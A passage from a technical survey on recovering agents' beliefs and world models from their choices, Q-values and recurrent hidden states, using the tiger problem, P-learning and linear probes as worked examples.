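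With ten trials and a true probability of 0.3, the chance of at most 2 successes is 0.383 and the chance of more than 2 is 0.617, so at k = 2 the agent chooses "more than 2". The chance of at most 3 successes is 0.650, so at k = 3 it chooses "at most 3". The switch point k* is therefore 3, and the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. Richens and colleagues use a slightly different estimate, k*/n, to prove their general error bound, and here it gives exactly 0.30. A perfect agent would switch at 3 for any true probability p between about 0.259 and 0.355, so choices over only ten trials cannot determine p to two decimal places.

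An imperfect agent may choose the less likely alternative when the two probabilities are close. At k = 2, an agent that wrongly chooses "at most 2" succeeds 0.383/0.617 = 62% as often as it could. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 cannot make this mistake, so its switch point stays at 3, but an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 can, so the evaluator might find a switch at 2 instead.

The opening action is important in this design because, with one-step goals, even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the goal. If every action were equally likely to reach it, any choice would be optimal, whether that probability was 0.01 or 0.99. The same action expresses the agent's choice and produces the outcome, so the agent never gets to bet for or against the same event. In an either-or goal, the opening action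 only places the bet. The last turn of the tiger problem is also a single step, but there the agent can compare opening a door with listening, which has a known payoff.

### How accurate the recovered probability is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate p̂ is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where N is the maximum depth of the goals. Each trial takes two steps and the opening action takes one, so n trials need a depth of 2n + 1. For a perfect agent the bound reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the standard error an experimenter would get from watching n trials directly.

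With p = 0.5, a depth of 101 (50 trials) and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90) ≈ 0.075, so the evaluator can place the probability between roughly 0.42 and 0.58.

With p = 0.01 and everything else the same, the bound is √(0.0198/90) ≈ 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero. To reduce the bound to half the probability, the evaluator would need an agent that is equally competent at goals of depth 881, or 440 trials. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited horizon or some failures may not need to learn rare transitions. This is a problem for safety evaluations, which often concern rare and very bad outcomes.

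They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The simplified version asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents at each level of experience. The mean error in the recovered probabilities fell with both experience and depth:

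| Maximum depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's worst-case assumption. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. The errors hardly change beyond a depth of 100, which suggests that the remaining errors came from the agents' own ignorance. With 20 states and 5 actions, 500 steps give an agent an average of five observations of each state-action pair, too few to learn the probabilities well.

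Each of these agents chose its actions by planning with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a world model from an agent's choices when the agent is known to have one. It does not test the more surprising part of the theorem, which covers agents without an explicit model.

### The environment's probabilities or the agent's

Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes only that the agent does well according to its own world model. The procedure and error bound stay the same, but the estimate now approximates the probability in the agent's model instead of the true probability.

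Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the agent believes it is 0.2. The agent then puts the chance of at most 1 success in ten trials at 0.376 and the chance of at most 2 at 0.678, so it switches at k = 2. Under the variant, the evaluator correctly infers a belief near 0.2 from this switch, but under the original assumption the evaluator would take it as evidence that the true probability is near 0.2. The evaluator can detect that mistake from success rates. At k = 2 the agent chooses an alternative with a chance of 0.383 over one with a chance of 0.617, a shortfall of 38%, so an evaluator who had assumed a failure rate of 0.1 would see that the assumption was false.

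This variant serves a similar purpose to Savage's theorem but requires less of the agent. Savage's agent must have a consistent preference between every pair of acts, whereas Richens and colleagues need only the agent's top choice for each goal and allow it to plan imperfectly. They also note that a theorem like Savage's can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts completely at random, which nobody would take as evidence that the agent had learned anything. Their variant has a related limit, because it assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it, and it still returns a number when that assumption is false.

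### Random policies and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent's policy has no randomness, which excludes most language models, and that the agent can see the true state, which excludes the tiger problem. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For random policies, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the two opening actions and looks for the threshold at which the more probable one changes. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would succeed half the time whatever p was. The best possible agent never succeeds more than all the time, so the coin-tosser has a failure rate of at most one half and reveals nothing. Below that limit, the error is at most

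√( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

and n is again the number of trials. With p = 0.5, 50 trials and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to about 0.121, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but L grows without limit as the failure rate approaches one half. An evaluator who sees only actions also has to repeat each goal many times to find out which opening action is more probable.

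Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most 3 successes in ten trials" covers every order in which they could occur, and the two alternatives together cover 1,024 sequences. The simpler goals cover only two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. With p = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures (probability 0.343) to one success, and one success to four failures (0.240). These two choices place p between about 0.276 and 0.318, a tighter range than ten trials gave above. For deterministic agents, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound that Richens and colleagues proved, though they also show that the error of a perfect agent falls as 1/n.

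Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies still holds when the state is hidden and the agent receives only noisy observations, or even no useful ones. The evaluator recovers the transition probabilities between the true hidden states. In the tiger problem, these are the probability of 1 that the tiger stays put while the agent listens, and the probability of 0.5 that it ends up on each side after the agent opens a door. The procedure does not recover the accuracy of the sounds or the agent's belief about where the tiger is now.

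An agent can demonstrate knowledge of states it cannot see because Cifuentes defines the goals in terms of the true states, and an outside observer decides whether the agent has achieved them. After the opening action, the agent can succeed as often as possible by moving at random, since it will eventually visit the right state and take the right action often enough. It may complete the goal without ever knowing that it has. Only the opening bet requires knowledge of the dynamics, and the best bet does not depend on anything the agent has observed. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Recovering the transition probabilities could also fail if the goals referred to observations instead. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent's choices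 cannot reveal them.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to the agent's current situation by considering bets on what the agent will observe if it takes certain actions, given its history so far. The probabilities of these future observations make up the agent's predictive state. Fair bets reveal only which result is more likely, so they generally don't identify the predictive state. Offering the same bet at several thresholds does identify it, because the threshold at which the agent changes its answer shows how large the probability is.

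In the tiger problem, the probability that the next sound comes from the left is 0.745 after one sound from the left and 0.829 after two. At even odds, a competent agent bets on the left both times, so its choices don't distinguish the two cases. If the bet is worth taking only above a probability of 0.8, the agent declines it after one sound and accepts it after two. The evaluator can then work backwards from the probability of the next sound to the belief about the tiger. The probability of a sound from the left is 0.15 + 0.7b, where b is the belief that the tiger is on the left, so 0.745 corresponds to b = 0.85. This step requires knowing how accurate the sounds are, or how accurate the agent takes them to be. The guarantee again depends on the agent's competence, this time on average over the bets.

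### Using the method to compare agents

This method is mainly attractive for comparing architectures because one procedure works for every agent that satisfies the assumptions. It needs no access to weights or activations, so an evaluator could apply it to a proprietary model. Probes have to be trained for each network, and Richens and colleagues note that this can leave it unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe. With either-or goals, the evaluator can use the same event, the same access and the same mapping from choices to probabilities for both a recurrent network and a language model.

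However, the competence assumption limits what an evaluator can learn by comparing agents. If two agents satisfy it, both estimates must lie close to the same true probability. At p = 0.5, with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, each estimate is within 0.075 of the truth, so the two can differ by at most 0.15. A larger gap means at least one agent is less competent than the evaluator assumed. To study real disagreement between agents, the evaluator has to use the variant that recovers each agent's own model.

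The agents also have to accept new goals. An evaluator can give a language model a goal in its prompt, but the model's choice may then depend on the wording. An agent trained on a single fixed reward has no input for a goal, so the evaluator would have to retrain it, and the retrained agent might have different beliefs. The evaluator could instead try to infer beliefs from the original agent's value estimates, but different world models can produce identical value functions.

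Even when agents accept goals, a full readout requires many goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Raising the threshold one step at a time over 50 trials takes up to 50 goals per probability, or 100,000 in total. Halving the range at each step reduces this to about six goals per probability, or 12,000 in total. Checking the failure rate is harder, because the evaluator has to know how often the best possible agent would succeed, and calculating that usually requires the probabilities the procedure is meant to recover.

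Planning errors are the most serious difficulty when comparing agents with different architectures. Suppose two agents both take p to be 0.3, but one of them is bad at judging sums of binomial probabilities and switches at 5 instead of 3. The procedure would give 0.45 as its estimate of that agent's p. The variant does not fix this, because it also assumes that the agent plans nearly as well as its own model allows. A language model that answers immediately and a planner that computes every probability exactly could therefore appear to disagree about the world when they differ only in how accurately they calculate. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate what an agent knows for this reason, and that probing the agent's activations may reveal knowledge that the procedure misses.

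## Beliefs inferred from value functions

A value-based agent computes a Q-value for every action before it acts. These values show an evaluator how much the agent prefers one action to another, while its choices show only which action it prefers. An evaluator who also knows the payoffs can try to work backwards from the Q-values to the agent's beliefs. In the tiger problem, this recovers the belief exactly. In larger problems, many different beliefs can fit the same Q-values, and which one an evaluator reports may depend on the calculation method.

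### Softmax readouts

A common shortcut ignores the payoffs. The evaluator passes the Q-values through a softmax and calls the result a belief.

Suppose that on the last turn of the tiger problem an agent gives probability p to the tiger being on the left. Opening the right door is worth 110p − 100 to it, and opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p. The gap between the two values is

(110p − 100) − (10 − 110p) = 110(2p − 1)

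A softmax over the two doors turns this gap into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−gap/T)), where T is the temperature. The evaluator has to leave out the third action, listening, because it corresponds to no position of the tiger. At a temperature of 1, the resulting probabilities are far too high. An agent with a belief of 0.55 has a gap of 11, and the softmax returns 0.99998.

The evaluator could instead tune the temperature on a case where the correct belief is known. After one sound from the left, the gap is 77, and a temperature of about 44.4 gives the correct belief of 0.85. But after two sounds, the same temperature gives 0.911 instead of 0.970. Tuning on two sounds gives a temperature of about 29.8, which produces the wrong belief after one sound.

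| Sounds from the left | Correct belief | Gap between the doors | Softmax at 44.4 | Softmax at 29.8 | Belief from inverting the payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 77.0 | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 103.4 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 108.8 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

No single temperature works, because a softmax recovers the belief only if the gap is proportional to the belief's log-odds. The gap is not proportional, since each new sound from the left adds the same amount to the log-odds but the gap can never exceed 110. At a temperature of 44.4, the readout would be only 0.923 even for an agent certain of the tiger's location.

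The softmax readout also depends on the size of the rewards. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1,000 instead of 100, an agent with a belief of 0.85 would have a gap of 707, and a softmax with a temperature of 44.4 would give a readout within a millionth of certainty. Two agents with the same belief but different rewards would therefore seem to disagree about where the tiger is.

Inverting the payoffs avoids all of this. Rearranging the formula for the gap gives

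p = 1/2 + gap/220

which returns the correct belief in every row of the table and needs no temperature. It also works when the agent has more decisions to come. Opening either door restarts the problem, so whatever the agent expects to earn afterwards adds the same amount to both values and cancels out of the gap.

Another advantage of the inversion is that it can fail visibly when no belief fits the agent's values, whereas a softmax would still return a plausible number. On the last turn, the two door values must sum to −90 whatever the agent believes. If an agent's learned values sum to −60, no belief about the tiger explains them, and the evaluator knows that the agent has either estimated the values badly or learned different payoffs.

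The evaluator needs to know what the Q-values measure. Some agents receive a bonus during training for keeping their actions varied, and their "soft" Q-values include it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) shows that a soft Q-value equals the ordinary one plus a constant times the expected entropy, or randomness, of the agent's later actions. If the bonus added 5.5 to the value of opening the right door, an evaluator who used that value alone would overestimate the belief by 5.5/110 = 0.05. The difference between the two doors' values would still give the right answer, because the restart adds the same bonus to both, but the bonus cancels this way in few problems.

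### Action probabilities

Many agents themselves use a softmax to pick actions at random, with better actions more likely. An agent that picks the right-hand door 85% of the time is not necessarily 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. Reading its action probabilities as beliefs is the same as applying the softmax readout, except that the agent has done the calculation.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018), a method for inferring beliefs from foraging behaviour, makes the order of the steps clear. It gives the probability that an agent with belief state b takes action a as

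π(a | b) = exp(Q(b, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b, a′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′. The belief is an input to the Q-values, and the softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities of actions. The temperature τ is a separate constant, which the method estimates from the behaviour along with everything else.

An evaluator who knows the temperature can reverse both steps, first multiplying the log-odds of the two actions by τ to get the value gap and then using the payoffs to convert that gap into a belief. If the temperature is unknown, the action probabilities constrain the belief only weakly. For example, if an agent picks the right one 85% of the time when it opens a door, its belief is 0.85 at a temperature of 44.4, 0.66 at 20 and 0.58 at 10.

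Designers usually choose the temperature for reasons unrelated to belief. A higher temperature makes an agent explore more. *Probability Bounding* (2025) notes that finding an appropriate value is still difficult. The temperature may also vary between states. In the economic model of *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (2024), it rises in states where the agent is less certain what its actions are worth. Such an agent might pick the right door only 60% of the time because its belief about the tiger is weak, or because its belief is strong but it is uncertain about the payoffs.

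High temperatures also make behaviour less informative. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the cognitive limits of simulated agents from their actions and tests the method at temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10. At 10, the estimates converged more slowly and ended up less accurate.

### Value equivalence

The tiger calculation recovers one unknown from one gap. An evaluator often wants to know much more, such as the agent's whole world model, but then there are usually more unknowns than Q-values to determine them.

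*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze in which the agent earns a reward only at the exit. The value of a cell is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the exit and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, every cell three steps from the exit is worth 0.729. An action's Q-value therefore shows whether the action brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to.

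*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both produce the same updates to those values. Grimm and colleagues see this as useful because an agent with limited capacity can ignore whatever does not affect its rewards. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticises classical methods for modelling irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle helps to explain the success of MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess by planning with a model it has learned. Evaluators should be cautious even when an agent has an explicit world model, because its designers may have trained the model only to get the values right, so its other predictions need not be accurate.

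### P-learning

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, showed how to recover a world model from Q-values in the simplest case, where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Subtracting the immediate reward from an action's Q-value and dividing by the discount factor gives the value of the next state. The evaluator then looks for the state with that value. In a maze, for example, if the result is 0.729 and only one cell has that value, the action leads to that cell. If several cells have that value, Adamczyk suggests considering only those near the agent's current position, or using value functions from other tasks to narrow the list. Assuming that actions lead to nearby cells is reasonable in most mazes, but that assumption comes from the evaluator, not the Q-values.

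Letcher and colleagues extend the idea to actions with random outcomes and to agents with several goals. They assume that the evaluator knows the agent's Q-values for each goal, its policy, the rewards and the discount factor. The Bellman equation, which Q-learning uses to train such agents, relates these to the unknown world model P:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

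Here r(s′, g) is the reward for reaching state s′ under goal g, and V(s′, g) is the value of continuing from there. M(s′, g) is therefore what arriving in s′ is worth to the agent. In the equation, an action's Q-value is the average of M(s′, g) over the states the action might lead to.

For a fixed state and action, this is a set of linear equations. If M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, Q is the list of the action's Q-values for all the goals, and P is the list of unknown probabilities, then

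MP = Q

Q-learning takes the world as given and adjusts the Q-values until the Bellman equation holds. P-learning, the method that Letcher and colleagues introduce, takes the Q-values as given and adjusts the world model. It starts from a guess P₀ and repeats the update

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ − α Mᵀ(MPₙ − Q)

The term in brackets is the difference between the Q-values that the current model implies and the agent's actual ones. Multiplying by Mᵀ (M with its rows and columns swapped) translates that difference into a change in each state's probability, and α sets the size of the step. Letcher and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough, the process converges to

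P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

I is the identity matrix, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that exists even when the equations have no solution or infinitely many. The first term is the part of the answer that the agent's Q-values determine. The second is the part of the starting guess that the Q-values cannot correct. Some of the guess remains in the answer unless the goals are varied enough that the columns of M are linearly independent, in which case M⁺M equals I and the second term is zero.

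Suppose an action has a Q-value of 0.95 and can lead to three states, worth 1, 0.9 and 0.9 to the agent. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the first state must have a probability of 0.5, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The other two states share the remaining 0.5, but we can't tell from the Q-value how it is split between them.

The plain update rule does not force the probabilities to sum to 1. Starting from a third for each state, it converges to about (0.340, 0.339, 0.339), which reproduces the Q-value but sums to 1.018. Letcher and colleagues therefore describe a variant that moves the numbers to the nearest valid set of probabilities after every step. Its results still depend on the starting guess:

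| Starting guess | Result |
| --- | --- |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) |

An evaluator who started from the first guess would report that the agent gives the second state a probability of 0.25, and one who started from the second guess would report 0.5. The agent is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the evaluators' guesses. If the third state were dangerous, the evaluators would also disagree about whether the agent considered the danger possible. They can honestly report only that the first probability is 0.5 and the second is between 0 and 0.5.

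A second goal removes the ambiguity. Suppose the states are worth 0.9, 1 and 0.9 under this goal, and the action's Q-value is 0.92. By the same reasoning, the second state has a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the third.

### How many goals are enough

Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are sufficient when the number of states is finite and the Q-values are exact:

| What the evaluator knows about the world | Goals that are sufficient |
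| --- | --- |
| Each action has exactly one outcome | 1 |
| Each action has at most N possible outcomes, and the evaluator knows which | N − 1 |
| Each action has at most N possible outcomes, and the evaluator does not know which | 2N − 1 |
| Nothing | As many as there are states |

These numbers hold for almost all reward functions, but some very common ones are exceptions. A single reward at the exit of a maze leaves many cells with equal values, so one such goal is not enough even when every action has a fixed outcome. Adding a little random noise to the reward in each cell solves this, since two cells will then almost never have exactly the same value.

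An evaluator may need Q-values for several goals to identify an agent's world model. Letcher and colleagues construct worlds with four or more states in which the Q-values for a single reward function are not enough, even if the evaluator has them for every possible policy and discount factor. For example, an action might lead to one of three dead ends, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step forever. Probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an average reward of 2 per step, so the action's Q-values are the same under either set of probabilities, whatever the policy or discount factor.

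Real agents have only approximate Q-values, and the effect of the errors depends on the type of world. If each action has one outcome, the evaluator looks for the state whose values across all goals best match the action's Q-values. Small errors don't change the result, because the correct state is still the best match. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, recovery is provably perfect if the errors are below about a tenth of the smallest difference between two states. If outcomes are random, every error in the Q-values carries over to the inferred probabilities and grows when states have similar values. In the three-state example, the values differ by 0.1, so an error of 0.02 in the Q-value moves the first probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

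### The experiments

Letcher and colleagues tested these results on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms, using agents trained with a neural-network version of Q-learning. They judged each extracted model partly by computing the best policy inside it for each of two goals the agent had never trained on, then running that policy in the real environment. At least one of these goals included cells the agent had to avoid.

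In the version where every move has a fixed outcome, one goal was enough to recover the world model without error once noise was added to the rewards. In a windy version, the agent moves in its chosen direction half the time and is otherwise blown to one side. Four goals were enough in that version for the planned policies to come within about 1% of the best possible return. The extraction procedure considered only the agent's cell and its four neighbours as possible outcomes, which reduced the unknowns for each action from 68 to 5.

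The hardest version has four teleporting cells, each of which sends the agent to a random cell in the opposite room. The theory guarantees success with 68 goals, but 20 were enough to bring the planned policies within about 0.1% of the best return. This is weaker evidence about the teleporting cells than it seems, because only 16 of the 272 combinations of cell and action start from one. Also, one of the two test goals ends the episode with no reward whenever the agent enters a teleporting cell, so a good policy for that goal avoids these cells and does not depend on where they lead.

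A model extracted from too few goals can lead to dangerous plans as well as slightly lower returns. In an early draft of the same paper, Letcher, Richardson and Foerster extracted models of a grid world with a forbidden cell. Planning with a model based on 40 goals produced the best safe route, but with 35 goals the route was suboptimal and with 30 it was dangerous.

The other two environments have continuous states, for which the theory generally requires goals that cover the whole space. Letcher and colleagues used only four goals in each. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent earned a reward for bringing the fingertip close to one of four points. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57 against the true values, but the extracted world model had an error of only 0.00012. Policies planned inside this model were close to optimal on new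 goals, including one that required a particular joint velocity, although the agent's rewards had depended only on position.

In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues extracted a world model with an error of about 0.007 from an agent trained on four positions. They then trained a second agent on four velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers suggest that agents with very different goals may encode nearly the same picture of the world.

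### The agent's model or the evaluator's

Q-values this poor can still contain a good world model if their errors are consistent. P-learning compares the Q-value of an action with the values of the states that might follow, not with the action's true value. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 overestimated every value in the three-state example by 0.2, the inferred probability of the first state would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, because the errors on the two sides of the equation nearly cancel. An error of just 0.02 in the action's Q-value alone would raise that probability to 0.70.

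The extraction procedure also contributes to the accuracy of the extracted world model. In Reacher and MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues represented the world model as a small neural network that predicts the change from the current state to the next one, and they initialised it to predict almost no change. This initial prediction is already nearly right, because a single step changes the state only a little in both environments.

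A rough calculation for MountainCar suggests that the extracted model's error of 0.007 is less impressive than it sounds. Positions range from −1.2 to 0.6, and the car moves at most 0.07 per step. If the error is normalised by the variance of the car's position, which is a common choice, a starting guess that the car never moves would have an error of about 0.006 on position. The extracted model must have predicted some movement, however, because planning with it worked on new goals, and a planner could do nothing useful with a car that never moves.

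The shared starting point is another possible explanation for the result with the two MountainCar agents. Letcher and colleagues used the same network, initial guess and sample of states to extract both models. Where the Q-values left something undetermined, the procedure would have filled it in the same way for both agents, so the models would share mistakes. The agents themselves may also have made similar mistakes, since they had the same architecture and learning algorithm. The factor of 42 is consistent with both explanations. A shared extraction procedure can therefore make agents look more alike than they are, which is the opposite of the problem with softmax.

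The best evidence that the Q-values matter comes from a larger experiment on Reacher. Letcher and colleagues trained ten agents at each of 42 network sizes and used the same extraction procedure on all of them. The agents that performed better had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. If the accuracy had come from the procedure alone, it would not have varied with the agent. So at least part of the model comes from the agent, though the correlation does not show how much.

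A unique answer is not evidence that the agent has a world model. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting world model, including the Q-values of an untrained network with random weights. An evaluator could run P-learning on such a network as a control, and could repeat the extraction from several starting guesses to see which probabilities change. The evaluator could also check the solution before forcing it to be valid. If the goals are varied enough that the starting guess doesn't affect the result, and the plain update rule returns probabilities that are negative or don't sum to 1, then no world model fits the Q-values exactly, and the valid model that the evaluator reports is only the closest fit. With too few goals, an invalid result doesn't show this. In the three-state example, the numbers summed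 to 1.018 although many valid models fit the Q-value.

Even if the Q-values determine a model well, the agent may not use that model. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value never has to compute the probability of a next state. Letcher and colleagues describe a model that fits the Q-values as "(one possible) subjective belief of the agent". In the terms used earlier, it is a belief that the agent's values imply. Successful planning inside the model shows that the Q-values contain information about velocities, for instance, but a separate planner had to extract that information before anything could act on it.

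P-learning has one clear advantage over inferring a world model from choices. The method of Richens and colleagues requires agents that are competent at long sequences of goals, whereas P-learning requires only ordinary single-step goals and places no requirement on how well the agent acts. But it requires access to the agent's Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to agents that do not learn any. They have not tested it on very large finite environments, and their theory for continuous environments with random outcomes covers only agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

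P-learning also excludes partially observable problems, such as the tiger problem, because it needs a value for every state, with one column of M for each. An agent that cannot see where the tiger is has no separate values for "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right", only values for what it has heard so far. If the agent is a recurrent network, those values depend on its hidden state, and the evaluator has to find out what the hidden state contains.

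## Beliefs decoded from memory

To train a probe on a recurrent network, an evaluator needs examples that pair hidden states with correct beliefs. In the tiger problem, the evaluator can let a trained network play many episodes and record its hidden state h after every sound. For the same moments, Bayes' rule gives the reference posterior b, the probability that the tiger is on the left. The evaluator then searches for weights W and a constant c that make

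b ≈ Wh + c

as accurate as possible across the recorded moments. This formula is a linear probe. The evaluator tests it on fresh episodes, and the network itself never changes.

Someone has to know the right answers for the examples. Most studies therefore use small artificial worlds whose probabilities the researchers chose themselves.

### What a probe reports

Researchers usually score a linear probe with R², the share of the variation in the reference posterior that the probe reproduces. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

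A classifier is trained on the true state instead of the posterior. From the tiger's actual location at each recorded moment, which the evaluator supplies, it learns to output a probability for each side. This is useful when the posterior is too hard to calculate.

A mutual-information estimate measures, in bits, how much information the hidden state contains about the belief. It detects any kind of relationship between the two, so it can show that a belief is present, but it doesn't give the belief's probabilities at a particular moment.

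With enough data and a flexible enough formula, a regression and a classifier both return the probability of the state given the hidden state. Suppose a network has received two sounds, but its hidden state retains only the second, which came from the left. In 74.5% of such cases, the first sound also came from the left and the reference posterior is 0.970. In the rest, the first sound came from the right and the posterior is 0.5. The regression returns the average posterior, which is 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85. The classifier returns the fraction of all these cases in which the tiger was on the left, which is also 0.85.

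### Probability or log-odds

A network can solve the tiger problem by storing one number, the count of sounds from the left minus the count from the right. Each sound from the left adds ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.735 to the log-odds that the tiger is on the left, so the log-odds equal the stored count times this constant. A linear probe trained to predict the log-odds can therefore predict them perfectly from the stored count.

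A linear probe trained to predict the probability does not, because the probability levels off as it approaches 1 and a straight line keeps rising. The last column below shows the best straight line when every count from −3 to 3 is equally common:

| Stored count | Log-odds | Reference posterior | Linear probe for the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.735 | 0.850 | 0.698 |
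| 2 | 3.469 | 0.970 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 5.204 | 0.995 | 1.094 |

This probe has an R² of 0.93, although it returns an impossible probability after three sounds. If the counts run from −6 to 6, its R² falls to 0.87. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the histories the evaluator chose.

A second network might store the probability itself. Its R² would be 1 when the target is the probability and 0.93 when the target is the log-odds, the reverse of the first network's scores. Both networks hold the same belief, but an evaluator who compared them by R² would rank them differently depending on the target.

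One remedy is a logistic probe, which applies a linear formula and then squashes the result to between 0 and 1. It fits the counting network exactly but would fit the other network less well, so an evaluator who does not know how a network stores its beliefs should try both kinds of probe. Log-odds also become infinite when evidence rules a state out, which makes them a poor regression target in many environments.

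Two papers give some reason to expect log-odds in recurrent networks. Zhao (2025), in *Linear Recurrent Memory in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a linear memory that exactly reproduces the scores that a softmax converts into the belief, if each state always leads to the same next state. Listening in the tiger problem meets that condition because the tiger stays behind the same door. If the tiger sometimes changed doors, old sounds would count for less than new ones and a simple sum would be wrong. Even so, *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports near-optimal predictions from purely linear recurrent networks with a final softmax. A hidden Markov model is a process whose hidden state changes at random and produces visible symbols, like a POMDP without actions.

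A memory can also store evidence without storing how reliable it is. In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026), an agent receives noisy readings of a hidden label that is either −1 or +1. The noise level is also hidden and changes between episodes. A single reading of 0.5 makes +1 almost certain if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, but gives it a probability of 0.67 if the standard deviation is 1.2. An agent that stored only its average reading could not tell these cases apart. Agents with a memory that tracks both a mean and an uncertainty had an average return of 0.919, compared with 0.924 for agents with a memory that keeps a single summary of the evidence. The gap was smaller than the variation between training runs, so performance alone did not show which kind of memory an agent had.

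### Recurrent networks and agents

In an early study, *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018), Guo, Azar and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks encode beliefs without being explicitly trained to. They trained networks to predict what an agent would see as it moved through simulated worlds. One network predicted the next image. Two others learned to tell a real future observation from a randomly drawn one, a method called contrastive predictive coding. One of these two also received the actions the agent took before that observation.

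A separate classifier then predicted the agent's position and orientation from each network's memory. In a small square room, the agent moved at random and saw only the area immediately around it. At first, the classifier spread its probability widely. When the agent saw the top wall at step 32, the classifier narrowed its prediction to three neighbouring states, and it settled on one after another 20 steps.

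Guo and colleagues found that all three training methods produced memories that encoded uncertainty as well as position, including in visually rich 3D mazes. But the memories captured objects better when those objects had more effect on what the agent would see later. In the complex mazes, contrastive predictive coding needed to predict many steps ahead and take account of actions. The three methods used the same type of recurrent memory, so a difference between two probes may result entirely from how the networks were trained rather than from their architecture.

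Lambrechts and colleagues compared five types of recurrent cell, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, in agents that learned Q-values from reward rather than learning to predict. In one environment, the T-Maze, a sign at the start shows the agent whether to turn up or down at the far end of a corridor, so the agent has to remember the sign for the whole walk.

In the T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information between hidden state and belief. The maximum was log₂(102) ≈ 6.67 bits, because there are 51 positions and two possible signs. Agents with more mutual information also collected more reward, with a linear correlation of 0.82 in the T-Maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other environments. The LSTM did badly on both measures in the T-Maze.

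In the shorter maze, no agent with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. However, the total number of bits does not show whether an agent remembers the sign, which is the one bit it needs to turn the right way. An agent that always knew its position but had forgotten the sign would have log₂(51) ≈ 5.67 bits and would still turn the wrong way half the time.

The comparison between cell types is also complicated because Lambrechts and colleagues measured each agent on the histories that its own policy produced. An agent that gets stuck near the start visits fewer states, which lowers the maximum mutual information it could have. Part of the correlation with return may therefore come from which states the agents visited. When the researchers tested the agents with more random behaviour, mutual information still rose during training, though it was lower when the behaviour was noisier.

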